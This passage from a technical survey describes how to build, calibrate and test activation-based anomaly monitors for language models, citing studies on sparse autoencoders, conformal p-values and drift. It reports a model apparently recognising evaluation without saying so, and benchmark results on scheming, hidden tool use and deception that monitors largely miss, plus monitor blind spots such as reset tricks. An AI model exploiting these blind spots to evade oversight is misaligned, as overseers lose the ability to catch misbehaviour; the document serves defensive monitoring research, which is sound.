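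Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) turn activations into text in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They train two copies of a language model together. One describes an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to preserve information about the original. The method needs no labels, and its output can describe a problem that nobody had thought to train a probe for.

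In pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated but did not say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings with other methods. They also had AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, and agents with access to the descriptions did better than the baselines.

However, the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true. One copy only has to write descriptions that the other can use, so a description could mislead a human reader and still allow an accurate reconstruction. The method also takes far more compute than a probe, because a language model has to write a passage for every activation it describes. In December 2026, Lindsey reported that such tools were forming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but were not yet reliable enough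 to be a primary line of defence.

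## How would a combined monitor be built, calibrated and tested?

A combined monitor would describe ordinary activations as a dense background plus a few dictionary entries, score each kind of departure from this description separately, and combine the scores into one alarm. No published system appears to test the whole design, but several test parts of it, and their results help with the details.

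### What existing systems cover

The closest test is the benchmark by Feng and colleagues, who added anomaly detectors to a supervised guard model but used no sparse dictionary. The gain reported earlier is an average, and it varied widely between kinds of failure. The table shows the share of each kind that the monitors caught on Gemma 2 9B, with thresholds that flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a language model.

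| Test set | Guard model | With Mahalanobis | With perplexity | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 61.1% | 70.0% |
| Deception about missing tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 8.5% | 0.1% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 45.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 58.6% | 59.9% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 88.1% | 89.7% |
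| Harmless Swahili (false alarms) | 0.0% | 98.4% | 10.9% | 97.8% |

The detectors helped most with jailbreaks and scheming, but every monitor missed nearly all the deception about tools. On hidden tool use, adding perplexity to the Mahalanobis score cut detection from 8.5% to 2.2%. Feng and colleagues averaged perplexity over the whole conversation, so a few odd tokens barely changed it. They then averaged it with the Mahalanobis score, which weakened the better signal. This is a reason to base the decision on the most extreme score.

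Chen and colleagues tested two monitors based on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The first, FreqMask-KM, groups safe replies with similar SAE latents into clusters. It scores a new reply by its distance from the nearest cluster centre, counting only the latents that are most often active. The second, LearnedMask-LoRA, adapts the SAE slightly to each cluster and scores a reply by the size of the reconstruction error. Across five models with at least 8 billion parameters, the two methods averaged AUROCs of 0.904 and 0.909, compared with 0.893 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.903 for a mixture of Gaussians. The advantage is small, and the tests covered harmful requests, toxic language and jailbreaks but not deception.

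Johnston and colleagues tested dense and sparse scores on the same models, but separately. The closest match to a dictionary trained on what remains after the background is removed comes from work on images. *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (2026) describes a system that takes the difference between each image patch and a stored representation of normality, then trains an SAE on those differences.

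### Choosing layers and fitting the background

Different kinds of misbehaviour seem to show up at different depths. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, measured how much the activation at a prompt's last token changes from each layer to the next. Jailbreaks stood out most in early layers, and backdoors mostly in the later half of the network. Prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model processes, stood out in middle layers. Min and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, but it suggests that a monitor at one layer would miss some threats. Each monitored layer needs its own dictionary, so three or four layers spread over the model's depth would be a reasonable start.

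The builder must also decide which activations to read at each layer. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports that in a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, attention outputs have an effective rank of about 60% of their dimensions, compared with about 90% for the residual stream. A smaller normal subspace should therefore be enough for attention outputs. The residual stream is still the safer choice because it also contains the outputs of every other component, but its high rank means that a small normal subspace will leave a lot of ordinary variation for the dictionary to describe.

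The fitting could go as follows:

1. Collect trusted conversations and divide them into sets for fitting, calibration and testing, keeping all conversations from one customer in the same set. Set aside the tokens with extreme coordinates and model them separately.
2. Run PCA on the remaining activations to get one mean μ and one set of directions P, with perhaps 100 components.
3. Sort the activations into regions by kind of text and position. For each region c, estimate the mean m_c and covariance C_c of the coordinates z = Pᵀ(x − μ).
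4. Train one SAE on the subspace residuals r from all regions. Its reconstruction r̂ is the sparse part, and e = r − r̂ is the unexplained remainder.
5. For each region, record how often and how strongly each latent is active, and the usual size of e.

Sharing P and the dictionary between regions keeps the number of values to estimate small. A covariance matrix for 100 coordinates has 5,050 distinct entries, compared with 8.4 million for all 4,096 dimensions. With 10,000 independent activations in a region, the estimated variances would mostly be within about 20% of the true values.

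Chen and colleagues provide some evidence that dividing activations into regions makes the background simpler. In Llama 3 8B, explaining 90% of the variance took 72 components for the SAE latents of all safe replies together, and 22 for the most common latents within a typical cluster. These figures come from the last token of each reply, so they may not hold at other positions. A builder could instead predict z from earlier tokens, much as Lubana and colleagues do, but would still need the fixed regions to catch slow drift.

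### Four scores and their blind spots

The dense score measures how unusual the coordinates are for their region:

T² = (z − m_c)ᵀ C_c⁻¹ (z − m_c)

The sparse score looks for latents that are rare or unusually strong. For each active latent i, let nᵢ be the number of reference tokens in the region on which that latent was at least as strong as it is now, and let N be the number of reference tokens in the region. The score is the largest value, over all active latents, of

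−log₁₀[(1 + nᵢ)/(N + 1)].

With 999,999 reference tokens, a latent scores 6 if its current activation is stronger than on any of them, and 2 if it is at least that strong on 1% of them. The monitor can therefore flag both a normally silent latent that activates and a common one that is unusually strong.

The remainder score is ‖e‖² divided by its average for the region. The last score comes from a supervised probe trained on full activations to detect known harms.

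| Score | What it covers | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| T² | Extreme positions inside the normal subspace, which leave no residual | Positions within the normal range for the region |
| Rarest latent | A single unusual concept too small to change the residual's total length noticeably | Concepts without a latent, or split over many common ones |
| Unexplained remainder | Concepts missing from the dictionary, and changes spread over many directions | Small changes along one direction |
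| Probe | Known harms, including those common in the reference data | Kinds of misbehaviour absent from its labels |

Min and colleagues say the clearest anomalies lie where normal data vary least, but Li and colleagues argued the opposite for images. The monitor should therefore keep both T² and the scores outside the subspace.

Results from Chen and colleagues suggest that rare latents could make the sparse score unreliable. Their method, FreqMask-KM, ignores rare latents. Counting all latents lowered its AUROC from 0.900 to 0.781 on GPT-oss 20B and from 0.856 to 0.766 on Gemma 4 26B, but made little difference on the other three larger models. The method sums differences across latents, so thousands of rare ones can add noise. A score based only on the rarest latent avoids this sum, but harmless rare latents could still cause many false alarms. The builder should compare that score with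 a version limited to latents that were active at least a few hundred times in the reference data.

Choosing the most common latents separately for each cluster also did badly, with an average AUROC of 0.790. This may be because it discards latents that are common elsewhere but rare in the cluster, which may be the best evidence of an anomaly. The proposed score keeps these latents and evaluates each one using its past activations in the region.

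### From tokens to conversations

False alarms add up over the tokens of a conversation, as they do over repeated checks of one task. If each token has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 and a conversation has 1,000 independent tokens, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

If a monitor falsely flags 1 in 10,000 normal tokens and these errors are independent, a normal conversation of 10,000 tokens has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. Correlation between neighbouring tokens would lower this figure by an unknown amount, so the builder should reduce each score to one value per conversation and calibrate on whole conversations, with separate thresholds for short and long ones.

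The highest average score over ten consecutive tokens suits brief departures, while the average over the whole conversation suits small but lasting ones. *TrajGuard* describes a more cautious rule that averages scores over eight tokens after dropping outliers, then over eight layers, and smooths the result over time. The score must stay above the threshold for three consecutive steps before a language model checks the reply. Across four models, this system stopped an average of 95% of jailbreak attacks with a false-alarm rate below 1.5%. It also measures closeness to known malicious instructions, so it isn't purely an anomaly detector. Because it requires the score to stay high, it could miss a departure that lasts only a token or two.

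The monitor also needs to combine scores from different layers. Min and colleagues standardise each layer's score and compute the Mahalanobis distance of the list of scores, which accounts for correlations between layers. This can dilute a signal that appears in only one layer. For one backdoor in Qwen2.5 14B, the best single layer had an AUROC of 0.989, yet the combined test missed 10% of the attacks. Taking the highest standardised score across layers is a simple alternative to compare.

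### Turning scores into p-values

T², the latent score and the probe's output have different scales. The monitor can put them on a common scale by converting each into a p-value, the chance that a normal conversation would score at least as high. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a method that uses only ranks. The builder first scores n normal conversations that played no part in fitting. If a new conversation scores S, then

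p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as S) / (n + 1).

With 9,999 calibration conversations, four of which score at least as high as the new one, p is 5/10,000, or 0.0005.

The method requires exchangeability, which means that the calibration conversations and a normal new one are equally likely to appear in any order. The new conversation is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so the probability that p ≤ α is at most α. This holds for any score and any distribution, so the monitor no longer depends on activations being Gaussian.

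Exchangeability can fail in ordinary use when users bring new subjects, a model update shifts the activations, or someone writes prompts to defeat the monitor. *Conf-Guard* (2026), a method for detecting jailbreaks over several turns, calibrates on 5 to 100 whole conversations. Its statistical guarantee occasionally failed when the method was calibrated on ten attack strategies and tested on three others.

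The rank-based method works well when calibration and test data match. *ConformalGuard* (2026) applies it to language models that classify text, for example by screening emails for phishing. At a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the rank-based method stayed within the target, while other ways of setting the threshold missed it by about 1.2 percentage points on average.

The calibration data must stay out of every fitting step. Min and colleagues aimed for 10% false alarms using 200 clean examples, but the rate in their backdoor tests averaged 12.5% to 15.7%, depending on the model. They left out each example in turn when estimating the correlations between layers, but had already used all 200 to estimate the mean and standard deviation of every coordinate. The calibration examples therefore looked slightly more normal than new ones would, which may explain part of the excess.

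### Combining the p-values

The simplest combined rule raises an alarm if the smallest of m p-values is at most α/m. The chance that any of the m scores raises a false alarm is then at most α, however the scores depend on each other. With four scores and a target false-alarm rate of 0.1% of conversations, each score gets a limit of 0.025%. The builder can also divide α unequally, for instance by giving half of it to the probe if known harms are the main concern.

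This correction is stricter than necessary when the scores rise and fall together. If all four always flagged the same normal conversations, the real false-alarm rate would be only 0.025%. A builder with enough data can avoid the extra strictness by computing the smallest p-value for each conversation in a second calibration set and ranking a new conversation's smallest p-value among those.

*Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) describes a related method for detecting made-up answers. It converts several scores into rank-based p-values, sorts them and compares each with a different threshold. This rule can also flag an answer when several scores are moderately unusual, which a rule based only on the smallest p-value would miss. It would be worth testing on activations.

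A limit of 0.025% requires a lot of calibration data. The smallest possible p-value from n calibration conversations is 1/(n + 1), so with fewer than 3,999 conversations no score could reach the limit. With exactly 3,999, the threshold is the highest calibration score, and the real false-alarm rate has a 5% chance of being at least three times the limit. With 100,000, the real rate would typically be within about 20% of the limit.

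The basic guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets, but an operator has just one. Bates and colleagues construct stricter p-values that are valid, with a chosen probability, for the particular set in use. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) gives a threshold on a running safety signal that controls risk either on average or with high probability. The stricter guarantee is better for a monitor that will check millions of conversations using one calibration set, although it raises the threshold somewhat.

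### Rare cases and reviewers' time

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose 100 of 10 million conversations are bad, and the monitor catches 80% of them with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. It raises 80 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are true. Reviewing all the alarms would take about 840 hours at five minutes each.

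A language model could read the flagged conversations before reviewers do, as in the cascades described earlier. If it passed on 90% of the true alarms and 2% of the false ones, reviewers would see about 270 conversations, and the number of bad conversations caught would fall from 80 to 72.

An operator could instead limit the share of alarms that are false. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for many simultaneous tests, controls this share on average when the p-values come from one calibration set. Given N conversations and a tolerated share q of false alarms, the procedure finds the largest R for which the R-th smallest p-value is at most qR/N, then flags the R conversations with the smallest p-values.

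For half of 160 alarms to be true in this example, the limit on p would be 0.5 × 160/10,000,000, or 8 in a million. That requires at least 124,999 calibration conversations for a single score, and more after correcting for several scores. The monitor would also have to keep catching 80% of bad cases at a false-alarm rate 125 times lower than before. No result on language models suggests that an anomaly detector can do this.

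### Computing cost

The dense part needs very little compute. An 8-billion-parameter model performs roughly 8 billion multiplications per token. Projecting a 4,096-dimensional activation onto 100 components and back takes 2 × 4,096 × 100, or about 820,000 multiplications, which is 0.01% of the model's total. An SAE encoder with 65,536 latents takes 4,096 × 65,536, or about 268 million, which is about 3%. Decoding adds little because only the active latents contribute.

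Running such an encoder at four layers would add about 13%. With 16,384 latents per layer, the total falls to about 3%, but smaller dictionaries leave out more concepts. Running the encoder only when the residual is unusually long would save computation, but it would miss changes that barely alter the length, which the sparse score is meant to detect.

Reading the activations also slows the model very little. Gao found that capturing one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, without scoring it, added no measurable delay for single requests and 0.067% for batches of eight. With scoring included, Min and colleagues' system kept throughput within 0.1% of normal, but it scores only the last token of each prompt.

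### Testing the design

The main test is whether the four scores together catch more than the best simple monitor at the same false-alarm rate. The comparison should include the probe alone, a Mahalanobis detector alone and a guard model that reads the text. The builder should choose the layers, the number of components and the dictionary before looking at the final test data.

The builder can check whether each part works as intended by adding a vector of known length to real activations, on one token, ten tokens or a whole reply, and measuring how often each score responds.

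| Planted change | Score that should respond |
|---|---|
| Along a normal direction, well beyond its usual range | T² |
| Along a dictionary direction outside the normal subspace | Rarest latent |
| Along a direction that the dictionary reconstructs poorly | Unexplained remainder |
| Spread evenly over all directions outside the subspace | Unexplained remainder |
| Along a normal direction, within its usual range | None, unless the value is unusual for the region |

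The test in the last row measures a known blind spot. Adding vectors to recorded activations tests only the scores at the layer where the activations were recorded. To measure how a change affects later layers, the builder has to add the vector while the model runs.

Removing one score at a time shows whether each is worth keeping. After removing one of four scores, the builder should raise the false-alarm limit for each of the others from 0.025% to 0.033%, so that the total stays the same. The builder should also count the bad conversations that only one score caught.

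The final test needs kinds of misbehaviour that weren't used in development. Related kinds must be held out together, because Feng and colleagues found that training on one form of deception about tools improved detection of the other. They also tested whether more varied training data would make anomaly detection unnecessary. For each kind of failure, they compared one guard model trained on the six other kinds with the combined detections of six guard models, each trained on just one of those kinds. The single model did much better on hidden tool use and scheming, but about the same on most of the rest. Broader training therefore helps detect some new kinds of failure, but operators can't rely on it to help with all of them.

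A combined monitor should also be tested on harmless text that is unfamiliar to it. When Chen and colleagues added two such kinds of text to their test data, the AUROC of FreqMask-KM fell to between 0.27 and 0.75 across six models. They then adjusted the scores in each cluster using 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the harmless novel data, which raised the AUROC to between 0.96 and 0.99. However, the labelled examples came from the same kinds of text as the test. Testing on other kinds of novel text, left out of every adjustment, would show how well the monitor handles text it was not adjusted for.

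The results should give the share of bad conversations caught at fixed false-alarm rates, such as 0.1% and 1%, separately for each kind of misbehaviour. Detection at a low false-alarm rate can differ widely even when AUROC is nearly the same. FreqMask-KM had almost the same AUROC on Ministral 8B (0.914) and Qwen3 8B (0.915), but at a 5% false-alarm rate it caught 68% of unsafe cases on Ministral and only 43% on Qwen3. Even a test with 100 bad cases leaves considerable uncertainty. If the monitor catches 80 of them, the true detection rate could easily be anywhere from 71% to 87%.

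False-alarm rates should also be reported by group, because an average that meets the target can hide a much higher rate for some users. In Gao's test on AI agents, a monitor that read only observable information had a false-alarm rate of 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks involving the messaging service Slack.

### Drift and refitting

A monitor can become less accurate when its model is updated. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two models and tested them without retraining after 12 kinds of update. Quantization, which stores the weights with less precision, had little effect, and fewer than 4% of probes lost 0.05 or more in AUROC. After LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices, 43% lost that much. For probes that detect harmful prompts, the median loss across all updates was 0.024 in AUROC but 10 percentage points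 in detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate.

Retraining the probes on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, so the information was usually still there but in a slightly different direction. Duan also found that a less demanding repair, realigning the new activations with the old ones without any labels, fixed all 111 damaged cases in a targeted test.

Anomaly scores may be more fragile than probes, because any shift in normal activations looks like an anomaly. Suppose an update shifts each of 100 independent coordinates by half a standard deviation. T² then rises by 25 on average, and for Gaussian data, a threshold set for a 0.1% false-alarm rate now produces a rate of about 9%. The operator should recalibrate all four scores after every fine-tuning and check them after quantization.

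The p-values can also reveal gradual drift. If the monitor handles 10,000 normal conversations a day, about 100 should have a p-value of at most 0.01 on any one score, give or take about 10. A day with 150 suggests that traffic or the model has changed. This check needs a large calibration set because all the p-values depend on it. Bates and colleagues show that Fisher's test, a common way to pool p-values, has a false-alarm rate of about 20% instead of 5% when there are three times as many new cases as calibration cases.

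Conversations that reviewers judge harmless can be added to the reference data. When Feng and colleagues added 20 Swahili conversations to the data for their Mahalanobis detector, false alarms on Swahili fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, with no loss in average detection. But adding 20 harmful conversations by mistake might make similar ones look just as normal, so new reference data need the same protection as the original set.

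### What a reviewer sees

An alarm should come with enough information for a reviewer to judge it quickly. The reviewer needs the conversation, the tokens where the score peaked, and the p-value of each score. For a latent, the display can add examples of text that normally activates it and how often it usually activates in that region. For T² or the remainder, which have no ready-made description, the display can show the most similar normal conversations and a language model's description of the activation.

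The display can also show whether a latent caused the alarm. In *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability*, the system uses a vision-language model to label the SAE's features. It also edits those features and scores the result again with the same detector. An activation monitor could run a similar test by subtracting the latent's contribution and recalculating all the scores. If the alarm persists, the latent's label is at best a partial explanation.

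Reviewers could sort alarms into misbehaviour, harmless novelty and technical faults. Confirmed misbehaviour provides labels for the probe, and harmless novelty can be included in the next fit. TrajGuard resets its running score when its language-model judge classifies a reply as safe, so the same passage doesn't raise repeated alarms. A combined monitor could do the same but should keep a record of the earlier alarm, in case someone uses a harmless oddity to trigger a reset before misusing the model. Reviewers should also read a random sample of conversations that raised no alarm, to look for misbehaviour the monitor missed.
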